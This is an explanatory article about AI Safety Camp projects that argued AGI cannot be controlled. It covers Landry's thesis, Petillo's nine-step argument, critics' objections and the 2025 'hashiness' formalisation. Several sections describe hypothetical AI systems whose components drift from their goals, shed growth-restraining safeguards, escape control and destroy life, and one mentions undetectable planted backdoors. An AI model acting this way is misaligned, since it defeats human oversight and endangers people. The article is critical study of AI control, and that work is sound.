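# AI Safety Camp projects on whether AGI can be controlled, led by Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen

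## The camp, the organisers and the argument they wanted to prove

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a part-time research programme, mostly online, in which small teams spend a few months on a project about the safety of artificial intelligence. It began in April 2018 with twenty people in five teams on Gran Canaria, and its tenth edition, in early 2025, had about thirty teams. Between 2022 and 2025, three of its projects took up the thesis that nobody could ever control artificial general intelligence (AGI) well enough to keep it safe for humans, and that careful reasoning can establish this before anybody builds it. The thesis comes from Forrest Landry, a systems thinker with a background in analytical philosophy. Remmelt Ellen, one of the camp's organisers, has done much of the work of explaining it to other researchers.

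A proof would matter because most technical work on AI safety assumes that AGI can be controlled and that the task is to find out how. If it can't be, as the 2025 project proposal *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* argues, effort should move from making AGI safe to restricting its development.

### How the camp works

Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen described the format most fully in their call for the 2024 edition. To propose a project, a person needs an idea and some research experience; one year of a PhD or an earlier safety programme is enough. The organisers comment on the draft, talk to the applicant, and judge the revised version. They ask how the project would make the world safer, whether a remote team could do it in three months, what harm it might do, and whether the applicant can complete it. The camp then publishes the accepted plans, and other people apply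 to join a particular project. The research lead interviews them and picks the team. One member also acts as coordinator, scheduling meetings and checking on tasks. Teams meet weekly, arrange their own working hours and present their findings at a final online weekend.

AI Safety Camp (2023) asked members for at least ten hours a week for the edition that ran from 4 March to 18 June 2023. In its 2024 call, it asked for five. Over fifteen weeks, these come to 150 and 75 hours a person, both less than a month of full-time work. For the 2026 edition, the camp required project leads to give ten hours a week.

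The camp is mainly a way into AI safety research. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the organisers commissioned, concluded that the camp's largest contribution is producing safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, and estimated that they make up 5–10% of participants. A project's place in the programme means that the organisers thought it was worth trying, not that they endorsed its results.

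### Landry, Ellen and the three projects

Landry supplied the argument and supervised attempts to restate it. With the help of computer programs, he had worked it out in his own analytical language, which other researchers found hard to follow. Ellen summarised the argument, recruited people and organised the work.

Ellen helped run the camp and also led projects on this thesis. Ellen helped organise the first edition, and in 2024 Ellen and Linsefors ran the camp alone for 159 participants, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. That year Ellen was also the primary reviewer of proposals about uncontrollable AI, while Linsefors reviewed everything else. The camp's repeated hosting of the thesis is therefore poor evidence that anyone outside Ellen's circle found it convincing.

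The projects were these:

- **October 2022 (seventh edition).** Landry's project on an "AGI Safety Impossibility Theorem", at an invitation-only retreat near Prague. In a later funding appeal AI Safety Camp listed it as "AGI Inherent Non-Safety".
- **March to June 2023 (eighth edition).** "Inquire into Uncontrollable Dynamics of AGI", which Ellen led, with Shafira Noh and Evelyn Yen as team members.
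- **January to April 2025 (tenth edition).** "Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability", an attempt to put part of the argument into mathematics. AI Safety Camp (2025) named Ellen as project lead, Landry as supervisor and Anders Sandberg, who had earlier written with Landry, as research lead. Thibaud Veron and Aybars Kocoglu completed the team.

The camp's list of outputs shows no such team for 2024, but that year's call devoted one of its two areas to restricting the growth of corporate AI, "given reasons" why AGI cannot be controlled sufficiently to stay safe. The claim the 2022 and 2023 teams had set out to explain had become a premise for campaigning. In 2026, according to AI Safety Camp, Ellen led a writers' circle on the safety failures of AI firms rather than another attempt at a proof.

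### What the words mean

Landry and Ellen take their definition of *control* from *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of theorems that bear on the limits of AI. System A controls system B to the extent that A can steer B into A's target states. A thermostat controls a room in this sense if it can hold the temperature between, say, 19 and 21 degrees. In *Limits to Control*, Ellen adds that a controller in practice has to detect effects, model and simulate them, assess how far they stray from the target, and then correct them. The controller can be a person, but the argument mostly concerns an AI trying to keep its own parts in line with its own goals.

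*AGI* usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, but Ellen and Landry mean something more physical. In its end-of-camp summary of the Uncontrollable Dynamics project, AI Safety Camp (2023) defined it as "self-sufficient learning machinery". Ellen later used the label "fully autonomous AI" for any assembly of artificial components that keeps learning from its environment and maintains itself there without humans or any other organic life. By this definition, a fully automated industry that mined its own ore and built its own chip factories could be AGI, but a model that writes excellent software is not if people manufacture its chips and repair the buildings that house them.

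Landry also distinguishes narrow from general AI, and Ellen reproduces the distinction in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*. Narrow AI works in a single domain, cannot alter its own base code, and has aims that its builders fully define. General AI senses and acts in many domains and can always modify itself. From this Landry infers that nobody can decide whether a general AI's builders alone fixed its aims.

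*Safe* means only that conditions on Earth stay within the range in which humans can survive, whether or not the AI does anything people would like. *Long term* means for ever in theory. In practice, Ellen first put it at more than a thousand years, and by July 2025 at hundreds of years.

An *impossibility theorem* is a proof that no solution to a precisely stated problem can exist. It applies only to the problem as stated. For example, Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually halt, though anyone can tell for many individual programs. Ellen wants a theorem of this kind that is proved by contradiction. The proof would assume that AGI stays safe over the long term and show that this assumption conflicts with what such machinery must do.

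Ellen and others in this circle favour the example of perpetual motion. Inventors spent centuries designing machines that would run for ever without fuel. The conservation of energy rules out every such machine, so there is no point in examining each new design. The activist group Stop AI, recruiting for its own project in the 2026 camp, wrote that "perpetual control is as impossible as perpetual motion". Physicists established the conservation of energy by measurement, and could not have done so by logic alone. A theorem about AGI would likewise need premises that are true of physical machinery, as well as valid steps from them to the conclusion.

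### Three claims about failure

Discussions of the subject slide easily between three claims of quite different strength.

The weakest claim is that control cannot be *guaranteed*. Brcic and Yampolskiy reach a similar conclusion about one family of results, those that build on Gödel and Turing and limit what anyone can deduce with certainty. They write that such results "deny 100%-guarantees for security". People rely on many things that lack such a guarantee.

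A stronger claim is that control will *probably* fail. This forecast requires estimates of how often errors arise and how many go uncorrected, and new evidence could raise or lower the estimated probability of failure.

Landry makes the strongest claim, that control must eventually fail, with lethal results. This does not follow from the absence of a guarantee. Suppose a self-maintaining system has a one in a thousand chance each year of slipping out of control for good. The chance that it is still under control after a thousand years is about 37%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the yearly chance instead starts at one in a thousand and halves every year, the total risk never exceeds 0.2%. Control is not guaranteed in either case, but it is bound to fail only if the risk stays constant. To establish Landry's claim, one would have to show that the risk from AGI cannot shrink fast enough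 to prevent eventual failure from being certain.

The 2025 proposal divides this work into two claims. The first, *uncontainability*, is that no control mechanism can detect and correct enough of an AGI's effects to prevent lethal outcomes. The second, *substrate-needs convergence*, is that those outcomes would occur because, over time, selection favours whatever effects meet the machinery's own physical needs, and those effects make Earth uninhabitable for humans. The 2025 team planned to prove uncontainability first and extend the model to convergence later.

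### The argument in nine steps

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), by Will Petillo, is the most concise statement of the whole argument. Ellen helped edit it for accuracy. Petillo takes no position on whether the argument is true and aims only to show that it is plausible, but he notes that some of its proponents think it can be proved. The post is about artificial superintelligence that can maintain itself, so the steps also apply to AGI in Ellen's sense.

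Petillo begins with an assumption behind much work on alignment, the effort to give an AI goals that people can live with. The assumption is that intentions settle outcomes: if a sufficiently powerful AI wants something, and nothing stronger opposes it, the thing will happen. Landry's argument is aimed at this assumption. It grants that engineers might succeed in building an AGI with good goals and asks whether those goals would last. For this purpose Petillo treats the AGI as a population of components, which may change, copy themselves and connect in new ways. Whether there is one AGI or several, and whether it arrives quickly or slowly, makes no difference to the reasoning, which runs as follows:

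1. Any system, including an AGI, can sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on the world only to a limited extent.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even the AGI cannot foresee.
3. Among those effects, some new parts of the system will act in more growth-oriented ways than the AGI intended.
4. Evolutionary selection favours these parts over parts that serve the original goals.
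5. The control an AGI would need in order to hold out against this selection exceeds the control available to any system.
6. Goals and parts that serve their own persistence most efficiently therefore replace the others, in growing proportion.
7. The physical needs of silicon-based machines and carbon-based life are incompatible.
8. Self-sustaining artificial systems have a competitive advantage over biological life.
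9. So the AGI eventually gives way to the pressure to expand, and destroys all biological life as a side effect, whatever values it started with.

Steps 1 and 2 rest on familiar facts about machines. Sensors are noisy and detect only part of what is there, actuators have limited reach, and every model leaves something out. Petillo adds that the errors grow as a system acts on the whole world, gains more interacting components and has to follow more complicated feedback loops. On this account, more intelligence does not remove the difficulty, because it requires more components, which bring more unforeseen interactions.

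In step 3, selection acts on more than random mutations. A cosmic ray may flip a bit, but the system also learns new code from its inputs, assembles new hardware and joins old parts together in new ways. Most harmful variants disappear and the AGI's safeguards suppress others, but some get through. Petillo compares them to cancer cells, most of which the immune system destroys, while a few resist and kill the host. Unlike a tumour, however, a growth-oriented component may help the larger machine to survive and spread, which makes the problem harder for the safeguards. Values can drift as well. The parasite *Toxoplasma* spreads by changing its host's behaviour, and an altered goal inside an AGI might spread in a similar way, perhaps to the benefit of the machine that carries it.

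Given such variation, step 4 is ordinary natural selection. The more a part is devoted to growth, the greater its advantage over the others. At first the new goals are likely to be added to the old ones, but complete replacement becomes more likely with time, as step 6 describes.

Step 5 is the one that needs a proof, because without it the earlier steps show only that selection and control compete, and control might win. Petillo calls the gap a difference in kind, not degree, but leaves out the proof and offers an intuition about simulation instead. The atoms in a box of gas move chaotically, but their motions average out, so a simple law predicts the pressure. A simulation of three bodies orbiting one another under gravity is easy to write, but small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially, so the predicted paths soon diverge from the real ones. A coarse model may be enough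 to control an AGI's effects if the world it acts in resembles the gas, but no model stays accurate for long if that world resembles the three bodies.

Commenters under the post agreed that step 5 was the main crux, and in a reply one of the argument's proponents sketched the two sets of effects a proof would have to compare. The first, *S*, contains all the effects that can feed back into the survival or growth of some component. The second, *C*, contains the effects that a control system can detect, model, simulate, evaluate and correct. Selection can act on anything in *S*, but control reaches only what is in *C*. The argument requires that for every possible controller some of *S* lies outside *C*, and that this remainder is large enough to carry the whole system away from its original goals. The hashiness model of 2025 was an attempt to make the limits of control precise enough for mathematics.

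Petillo spends much less time on the remaining steps. The evidence for step 7 is that factories make silicon wafers at temperatures and with chemicals that would kill a person. Petillo argues that a hybrid of human and machine would only move the conflict inside one body. Petillo treats step 8 as plausible on its face and leaves other writers to judge how likely it is.

The last step contrasts AGI with human industry, which also damages the living world. People have learned from local collapses that they depend on that world, so they have a lasting reason to hold back. Machinery on a different physical substrate would have no such reason built in. Step 9 therefore requires only that uncorrected effects go on accumulating until the conditions for life are gone, even if the AGI is neither hostile nor indifferent at the outset. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts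 on the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it.

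## The 2022 and 2023 projects and the objections to their argument

### Landry's texts from the 2022 retreat

Twelve researchers, one of them remote, took part in the camp's seventh edition, a retreat held from 9 to 18 October 2022. The camp's list of outputs places "AGI Safety Impossibility Theorem" in this edition, although a note in the same entry refers to the "AISC8 retreat". The note is evidently a mistake, since the eighth edition took place online in 2023. The list names only Landry for the project, and the camp's public records do not show who else worked on it.

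The entry lists thirteen texts by Landry. Two deal with how to tell the argument as a story. Five explain parts of the argument, including a comic, a Q&A on superintelligence, and a piece called "Substrate-Dependent Needs". The other six answer anonymised questions and sceptical counterarguments, under titles such as "Alignment Drift" and "Right Skepticism". The comic and the Q&A received only minor edits around the time of the retreat. "Math Expectations" responds to a grant investigator who had expected the formal reasoning to be in mathematical notation, which Landry does not use.

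The list describes none of these texts as a theorem or a proof. Landry's conclusion is worded like a theorem, stating that if AGI comes to exist and continues to exist, changes lethal to the whole human species will eventually follow. But a theorem needs exact definitions, stated premises and a derivation that other people can check. Ellen told readers who asked for a formal version that Landry had formalised most of the parts. He and Landry would first publish a summary without all the axioms and definitions, because they expected researchers to misread the formal version or give up on it.

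### Three separate inquiries in 2023

"Uncontrollable Dynamics" was one of fourteen teams in the eighth edition, as Remmelt Ellen, Linsefors and Uustalu (2023) report in *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp edition 8*. The team set out to understand Landry's argument, ask questions about it and find where it was ambiguous. Each of its three members pursued their own inquiry.

Shafira Noh looked for ways to connect the uncontrollability of AGI with Islamic thought. Noh began with how the Islamic tradition understands a machine as a being or non-being, reasoning that "safety", "danger" and "limitation" mean different things in different worldviews. Noh then narrowed the inquiry to the Islamic gift economy, in which people judge both a product and the whole system that produces it. This work is more relevant to the responsibilities of AI developers than to whether control is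 possible. The camp's list includes no publication from the project.

Ellen wrote for researchers, while Evelyn Yen, who published as Roman Yen, wrote for readers outside AI safety, believing that safe development needs the participation of everyone it affects.

Ellen's post, *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*, leaves out the formal reasoning. It argues that an AGI with good values is still subject to the limits on control, because it must control its own effects to keep to those values. Any general limit on control is therefore also a limit on alignment.

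Ellen adds that the shortfalls multiply across the stages of control. If detection, modelling, simulation, evaluation and correction each dealt successfully with 90% of the effects that reached them, only 59% of effects would be successfully corrected. But a control loop runs repeatedly, so an effect that lasts long enough for selection to act on it also gives the controller many chances to detect it. The multiplication matters most for effects that the controller misses every time, or that do irreversible damage before it catches them.

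Researchers already discuss *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of an AI with almost any goal to seek resources as a means to it. Substrate-needs convergence requires only selection, not planning of this kind. The post's most useful addition is Ellen's prediction that selection will remove safeguards that restrain growth, because they put the machinery at a disadvantage. Ellen compares such a safeguard to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria.

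If Ellen is right, control weakens over time, which is a much stronger claim than that control is imperfect. But the mechanism works only if machinery without the safeguard can arise and reproduce. If chip factories built only approved designs, for example, that would change which designs could survive and reproduce. Ellen's account treats the factories as changing components too, so the dispute is then about whether anything can keep them building only approved designs.

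### The barrier that machines would have to maintain

Yen's *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* summarises Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets*. Its argument differs from Petillo's nine steps and starts from chemistry. Carbon compounds mostly react between −100 and 500 °C, and silica compounds between 500 and 3,000 °C. Machines and living things therefore need different surroundings, and no animal or microbe eats machines. Yen concludes that humans can survive only behind a barrier.

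Humans could not hold such a barrier against machinery that commands far more energy, so the machines would have to maintain it. The barrier would also have to stay perfect forever, because a single gap could let through self-replicating machines that consume the living world. Yen then argues that humans would have nothing to offer in return. All human trade, in this account, comes down to physical labour, intelligence and reproduction, and AGI would need none of these from humans, so it would have no reason to keep the barrier up.

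Linsefors commented that the post had one "massive weakness". The argument shows that humans would be of no practical use to AGI, but alignment researchers already assume this. They want to build an AI that cares about people anyway, and the post gives no reason why they must fail. Linsefors added that much of the post describes competing machine life forms, an arrangement nobody expects to be safe.

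Landry replied that alignment depends on metabolism, meaning how an agent gets energy and materials from its surroundings. Under what Landry called "the general theory of alignment convergence", two agents' alignment will converge over time to the degree that they share a metabolism and diverge to the degree that they don't. The reply addresses Linsefors's point but relies on a new premise that needs support. An agent needs energy to pursue any goal, but this does not mean that the energy source determines the goal. Landry would need the selection argument to connect energy sources to goals.

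The barrier also may not need to be perfect. A small hole is fatal only if nothing can stop the machines that come through it, and the machines that maintain the barrier might hunt them down.

### Error correction

Engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. If three copies of a bit each fail independently once in a thousand times, a majority vote among them fails about three times in a million. More copies can make failure even rarer. One of Ellen's critics suggested that an aligned AI could use this kind of error correction to design a successor that would stay practically uncorrupted until the heat death of the universe. Mitchell, a commenter who argued with Ellen at length, proposed safeguards so redundant that disaster would require all of them to fail at once.

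In the discussion under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Ellen accepts that error correction works for bits, and that backups work in aviation, where the code does not constantly change. Ellen doubts that correction works for larger, less stable systems. Unlike a stored bit, which has a known correct value, a circuit that has just learned something new has no earlier copy showing what it should do, and its effects depend on everything connected to it. Ellen also argues that it takes many pieces of code to work out the effects of one, and that the monitoring code has side effects that also need monitoring. Checking takes time, and some effects may spread too far to contain before it is finished.

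These reasons count against the idea that a good error-correcting code would be enough. They show that a checker will miss some faults, but not that the missed faults will survive and spread. Ellen's example of hidden backdoors has the same limit. Someone who controls a neural network's supposedly random starting values can plant a behaviour that no feasible inspection will find. But an intelligent adversary designs that behaviour to be undetectable, while selection can only keep variants that happen to escape detection.

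Yen answers the objection with Rice's theorem from computer science, which states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. No detector can therefore sort all possible code into safe and unsafe. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* considers whether an AI could avoid this problem by running only code whose safety it can verify. Yen replies that nobody can confine AGI to such code, because AGI has "self-agency", which Yen defines as having no limits on the decisions it makes. Linsefors objected to this definition, saying there is no strong reason to build an AI like that. If Yen's answer depends on the definition, Rice's theorem adds little, since the definition already rules out restricting AGI to code that can be checked.

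Yen has a better answer to the proposal that an AI could return to an earlier backup when something goes wrong. Somebody has to run the new code and see the harm to know that a rollback is necessary, and by then it may be irreversible.

### Whether small errors add up

A commenter on Petillo's post accepted that some error is nearly inevitable but saw no reason why small errors must grow until the whole system fails. People operate many complicated systems with very low failure rates. They can work well below the limit of what they can manage and use the spare resources for backups that cancel out errors. More intelligence ought to make this easier.

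Petillo said the disagreement was over step 5, the claim that safety needs more control than any system can have, and agreed that the argument fails without it. He said AGI would differ from an airline or a power station in two ways: it would shape events across the world, and, unlike people, it would not depend on living things to survive. He posed the consequences for control as open questions.

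Landry gave the example of a Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, after two crashes of the same family of aircraft had already led to tighter controls. Landry imagined that a worker distracted by a text message forgot the bolts and an inspector having a bad day did not check them. A detail that a model omits may be the one that matters. Landry also said that control works "usually, for most kinds of problems, most of the time", which the commenter had not denied. The accident shows that lapses can combine, but not that they keep accumulating across a whole industry.

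Landry argues more convincingly that an AGI may keep producing new unknowns because it goes on learning and changing. In ordinary engineering, experience reduces the number of unknown factors. However, Landry gives no rates to show whether an AGI would produce unknowns faster than anyone could deal with them.

Ellen replied to the same commenter that small errors cancel out only if nothing consistently favours some of them over others. Selection, Ellen argued, consistently favours errors that help components persist and multiply, so controlling AGI would require finding and correcting these errors quickly and completely enough to prevent disaster.

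This is a good reason not to assume that errors average out, but it doesn't settle whether safeguards can outpace selection. Suppose a growth-oriented component multiplies by 10% a year and safeguards remove 20% of the copies each year. Its numbers then fall by 12% a year, even though selection favours it. If the safeguards remove only 5%, its numbers rise by 4.5% a year. Landry's conclusion requires that, for every possible set of safeguards, some dangerous variant eventually multiplies faster than the safeguards remove it. The replies explain how this could happen but don't show that it must.

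### An AI that watches its own drift

Another of Petillo's commenters thought that the argument described an "incompetent superintelligence" that used too little of its computing power to monitor itself. Petillo answered that it would fail because the task is impossible, however it allocated its resources. This reply clarifies the claim but gives no further reason to believe it.

Mitchell made the same point in the discussion of Ellen's post, arguing that one could easily describe toy worlds in which an intelligent system keeps its own evolution under control. Mitchell asked what about the real world makes this impossible for every possible mind, however good its sensors and control theory.

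Ellen answered that selection can act on far more effects than control can reach, a "fundamental inequality" between the two. Ellen argues that the gap widens as the machinery gains components, because the number of possible interactions rises exponentially.

A thermostat holds a room's temperature steady while tracking almost none of what the air molecules are doing, so the sizes of the two sets do not decide the question. The answer depends on whether effects outside the controller's reach can push the quantities people care about out of range. Ellen did not show that they can, and instead asked critics to show that the forces of selection are simple enough for the machinery to model. Ellen also relayed the opinion of a reader of the exchange, who thought the victory of evolution over control was "more asserted than proven".

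Yen considers a version of the thermostat point, that if humans need only a limited number of conditions, such as a suitable temperature, an AGI could monitor them. Yen mentions other kinds of toxicity but then returns to trade, saying that the AGI would have no reason to keep humans alive. This changes the subject from whether a well-meaning AGI could keep humans alive to whether an AGI would try.

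Some readers hoped to avoid the difficulty by giving an AI a goal that stays fixed as its understanding of the world improves. One relied on "natural abstractions", concepts that any sufficiently good model of the world would arrive at, and expected a capable, aligned AI to ensure that its successors were aligned too. Ellen replied that even a sound concept leaves out physical detail. No real wheel exactly matches the idea of a circle, and the omitted differences might have large effects later. This explains why a stable goal does not guarantee a stable outcome, but it does not show that the AI would be unable to correct the outcome. When the reader was confident that it could, Ellen asked for a detailed argument and said that the burden of proof lay with anyone who claimed that the risk of extinction could be engineered away.

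Another suggestion was that an aligned AI would discover the danger and shut itself down, as a villager bitten by a werewolf might die to save the village. Landry objected that this assumes the AI would keep caring about humans, which is the point in dispute. Petillo answered that the outcome would depend on timing. If an AI was already running across the world, shutting itself down might favour whichever components were hardest to switch off. An AI still confined to a laboratory would face far fewer unintended consequences, and might only have to convince its operators that building such systems was a bad idea.

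### Other places to live, and the time available

Mitchell also asked why machines would need to take over the Earth when they could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. Ellen argued that the components do not decide together to leave, and that those that stay have an advantage because leaving uses resources. Only some of them need to stay to make the planet uninhabitable.

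This is a serious reply to anyone who assumes that the Earth will be safe because there is room elsewhere. But it applies only if no authority among the machines can enforce a rule against staying, so it assumes that central control has failed or never existed.

Mitchell cited India as evidence that such rules can last, since its Hindu majority has long refused to eat cows despite their value as food. Ellen answered that cows and humans need much the same environment, that about 4,000 years of Hinduism is short compared with human evolution, and that restraint among machines would have to be almost universal. The last condition is demanding, but a system with effective enforcement might meet it. Ellen then declined to answer further counterexamples and asked Mitchell to go through the argument step by step. This may have been a reasonable use of limited time, but it left open whether enforcement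 could make restraint almost universal.

A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* suspected that any proof would rely on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually occurs. Petillo replied that the arguments he was summarising do not assume infinite time or a period too long to matter. According to Ellen's post, Landry estimates that selection among self-sufficient machines would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years.

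Ellen gives several reasons why machine evolution should be much faster than biological evolution. The first self-sufficient machines would inherit working software and factories, whereas early life started from almost nothing. Machines could copy code quickly between standardised parts and make new hardware in days or months, while humans take decades to raise another generation. Conditions on Earth are also further from what machines need than from what biological life needs, so machines would have more to change.

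These considerations make a short timescale more plausible, but deriving a figure of 500 years would require rates of variation, selection and correction, and the post gives no estimates of these. Accurate copying spreads a successful variant quickly, but it also makes accidental variants rarer and preserves the original goals and safeguards just as faithfully. Mitchell thought superhuman robustness might make failures so rare that nobody should expect one even over geological time, and Landry's estimate does not rule that out.

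Mitchell concluded that the considerations might show that AGI is unwise or practically impossible to make safe, but not that making it safe is logically impossible. Ellen answered that practical impossibility would also justify doing everything possible to restrict corporate AI development. This is a fair answer for policy, and it means the case for restriction can survive without the theorem. Ellen nonetheless continued to defend the theorem.

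When a reader of Petillo's post asked for a link to the proof of step 5, Ellen did not provide one. Ellen asked whether the reader would recognise a proof written in an unfamiliar analytical language, and said there was no point in moving on to the formal reasoning until people understood the argument's shape and premises. In Ellen's experience, explaining these usually failed unless the other person spent at least a fifth as much time trying to understand the argument as Ellen spent explaining it. Linsefors and the philosopher Anders Sandberg had put in that time, over three long calls, and Sandberg went on to attempt a mathematical version.

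## The 2025 attempt to put the argument into mathematics

### From a doubted toy model to a project

Before the project began, Ellen doubted that a toy model could capture the argument. A reader had asked for a short, fully specified case for uncontrollability, built on a simple set-up and ideally in formal terms. Ellen replied that these requirements conflict, because anything as simple as a toy model leaves out parts of the argument, while a fully specified argument has so many steps that readers give up. Ellen added that a formal argument also requires readers to learn its language, as Gödel's first readers had to. The reader conceded having asked for too much, but thought that even an incomplete toy model would greatly help explain the idea.

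Landry and Sandberg arrived at such a model over five conversations. The first, at a conference panel, was exploratory. The second dealt with the control theory of AGI, and the fourth with the inputs and outputs that connect the control system, the AGI and the human environment. The fifth produced the hashiness model. According to Ellen, conveying a model of uncontainability clearly to Sandberg took eight hours of conversation.

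Ellen posted *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* on 9 November 2024 to recruit a team. According to the proposal, "no theorem has been constructed in mathematical notation" that proves uncontainability from empirically sound premises. The team was to construct one and check it. By April 2025, it was to draft at least one paper that explained the premises and terms, put the hashiness model into mathematics, presented "any proof by contradiction" step by step, and set out where the proof applied. The word "any" allowed for a paper without a proof.

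The camp's own listing was more confident, telling applicants that the model "represents elegantly why 'AGI' would be uncontainable". It credited Landry with devising the model and Sandberg with translating it. Ellen later wrote that Sandberg and two mathematicians, evidently Veron and Kocoglu, were working on the formal version. Members were to write out the reasoning in their own prose, so that Landry could catch misunderstandings, and then spend a day with Sandberg at a whiteboard in Oxford or Stockholm. Two grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the collaboration. In December 2024, a mathematician from outside AI safety, whom the proposal does not name, was to start separate work towards a paper.

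### Hashiness and circuit complexity

Sandberg's summary, which the proposal reproduces, begins with the thesis to be tested, which is that the resources and "forcing ability" needed to guarantee the behaviour people want from an AGI become unattainable as that behaviour becomes more complex and abstract. Sandberg wanted a toy model general enough to cover systems of different complexity and simple enough to analyse rigorously.

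The model uses binary functions, which take a string of zeros and ones and return another string or a single bit. One function represents the AGI, and another represents the system meant to keep it aligned. The question is whether the alignment system can find a test, or *predicate*, that keeps the AGI function producing a desired output.

Two properties describe each function. Its *circuit complexity* is the number of elementary logic gates in the smallest circuit that computes it. Its *hashiness* is how thoroughly it mixes its inputs. The name comes from hash functions, which turn a file into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes about half the bits of a good fingerprint.

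Ellen connects this to human survival by imagining every sequence of outputs that self-sufficient machinery could produce. Some of these sequences would eventually make the environment lethal. If the lethal sequences all resemble one another, a controller can learn to avoid them. If they are scattered among the harmless ones, a controller can infer little about one sequence from another, because two nearly identical sequences can have opposite results. The model was meant to show that a control system, which is necessarily simpler than the machinery, could not tell lethal sequences from harmless ones, even if the AGI mixes its inputs less thoroughly than a cryptographic hash function. This would support step 5 of the argument, that control cannot reach enough of the effects on which selection acts.

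The model leaves out human beings because, Ellen argues, needing people is part of what keeps chip factories tolerably safe today. A factory that killed too many of its workers, or poisoned the towns that supply it, would have to close. Machinery that maintains itself is free of this constraint, so its safety would depend entirely on its own control mechanisms.

### A worked example with 20 bits

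Hashiness is not enough by itself. An illustration, which does not come from Sandberg or the team, uses functions that read 20 random bits and return one bit.

The simplest function copies one of its 20 input bits, so that bit alone is enough to predict the output. *Parity* returns 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Changing any input changes the output, so if one random bit is hidden, a prediction from the other 19 is right only half the time. Yet parity is easy to compute once all the bits are known. It takes a chain of 19 XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ.

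Most functions are much harder to compute. There are 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 bits, and circuits of 30,000 two-input gates can compute fewer than 2^1,013,000 of them, so nearly all need more than 30,000 gates.

| Function of 20 bits | Inputs that would change the output if flipped, on average | Gates needed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one bit | 1 | 0 |
| Parity | 20 | 19 |
| A function picked at random | About 10 | Almost always more than 30,000 |

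Parity scores higher on this measure of mixing than a random function does, yet it can be computed with a tiny fraction of the gates. Thorough mixing alone does not make a function hard to control, which is presumably why Sandberg's model also includes circuit complexity.

Even the two together are not enough, because controlling a function differs from predicting it. A controller that sees parity's output before it takes effect can correct it by flipping whichever input is easiest to reach, but with the copying function it has to flip one particular input. A controller with power over the output can add one gate that holds it at 0, whatever the 30,000 gates behind it compute. Like an off switch, this gate makes the function useless, but it works without any understanding of the function. A proof of uncontainability would have to show that an AGI's controller lacks such a gate, or that some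 effects get around it.

### What else a theorem would need

The argument also depends on what fraction of outcomes is acceptable. Suppose that an AGI's outputs are as unpredictable as those of a good hash function, but that the controller can test actions in a reliable simulation before taking one. If half of all outcomes are acceptable, the controller will find an acceptable action after two tries on average. If one in a million is acceptable, it will need about a million tries, which a computer can do quickly if each simulation takes little computation. If the fraction is one in 2^100, it will never finish. Ellen recognises this, saying that the model must include assumptions about how "targetable" the conditions for human survival are. A theorem would need a defensible bound on the fraction of acceptable outcomes, and a reason why the controller could not rely on such a simulation.

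Copying and parity give one answer and stop, whereas an AGI acts on its surroundings, senses the result and acts again. A harmful effect that doubles every round will be twice its original size if the controller detects it after one round, but 1,024 times its original size if it stays hidden for ten. Under the proposal, the project would explain how the proof applies to feedback repeated over time. The proof would work only if some harmful effects stayed hidden until they were too large to reverse, however the controller was designed.

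A sceptic who read the proposal guessed that the team would prove something like Rice's theorem or the good regulator theorem. The latter holds, on certain assumptions, that a controller can be optimal only if it contains a model of what it controls. Ellen called both theorems useful and took the good regulator theorem to limit how well a system can model something more complex than itself. But *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), which reworks the theorem in terms of how much a regulator simplifies the output of its world, notes that existing proofs cover only limited settings. The theorem is also about optimal control. A thermostat keeps a room habitable despite being far from optimal, so a theorem showing that AGI can't be controlled would have to rule out controllers that are merely good enough.

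The premises would then need evidence from the physical world. The proposal mentions Bell's theorem, a result about quantum physics with a short mathematical proof. Physicists spent decades verifying by experiment that nature behaves as quantum mechanics predicts. A proof about binary functions would similarly leave open whether factories, software and ecosystems behave like the functions in the proof. Ellen accepted the need for this work, writing that the team must publish an explanation of how its premises correspond to the physical world.

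### Whether designers could avoid the hard functions

Engineers choose functions that people can understand and test, rather than picking them at random. Functions that add numbers or check a message for errors belong to the tiny minority that small circuits can compute. A designer who wanted a controllable machine could build it from such circuits and limit how far a fault in one can spread to others. A theorem showing that nearly all functions are uncontrollable would not apply to this machine.

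Ellen's best available answer comes from the definition of AGI. Machinery that keeps learning acquires functions nobody designed, so engineers choose only its starting point. But they could also impose the rule Yen considered, under which the machine adopts only functions that a checker has verified. The checker would reject many harmless functions along with the dangerous ones, and the machine would learn more slowly.

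The argument would therefore have to show that no machine restricted to functions it can check could learn enough to maintain itself. That claim is precise enough that someone might be able to prove or refute it in a model like Sandberg's. However, Sandberg's summary doesn't discuss self-maintenance, only how hard a given function is to control. Even a complete solution to that problem would leave open whether an AGI has to contain the functions that are hard to control.

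Another possible answer is competition, since a machine that accepts unchecked functions might outgrow a more careful one. This returns to the selection argument, which the team had put off until after the proof of uncontainability.

### What the team produced

When the camp ended, AI Safety Camp described the project as "a first, exploratory step" in a summary that mentions no theorem. By then the project aimed to find out which parameters matter for controlling an agent and how fast the resources needed grow with them. AI Safety Camp asked whether to expect "linear scaling, exponential dynamics, or abrupt phase transitions", and whether there is any theoretical ground on which to build agent control.

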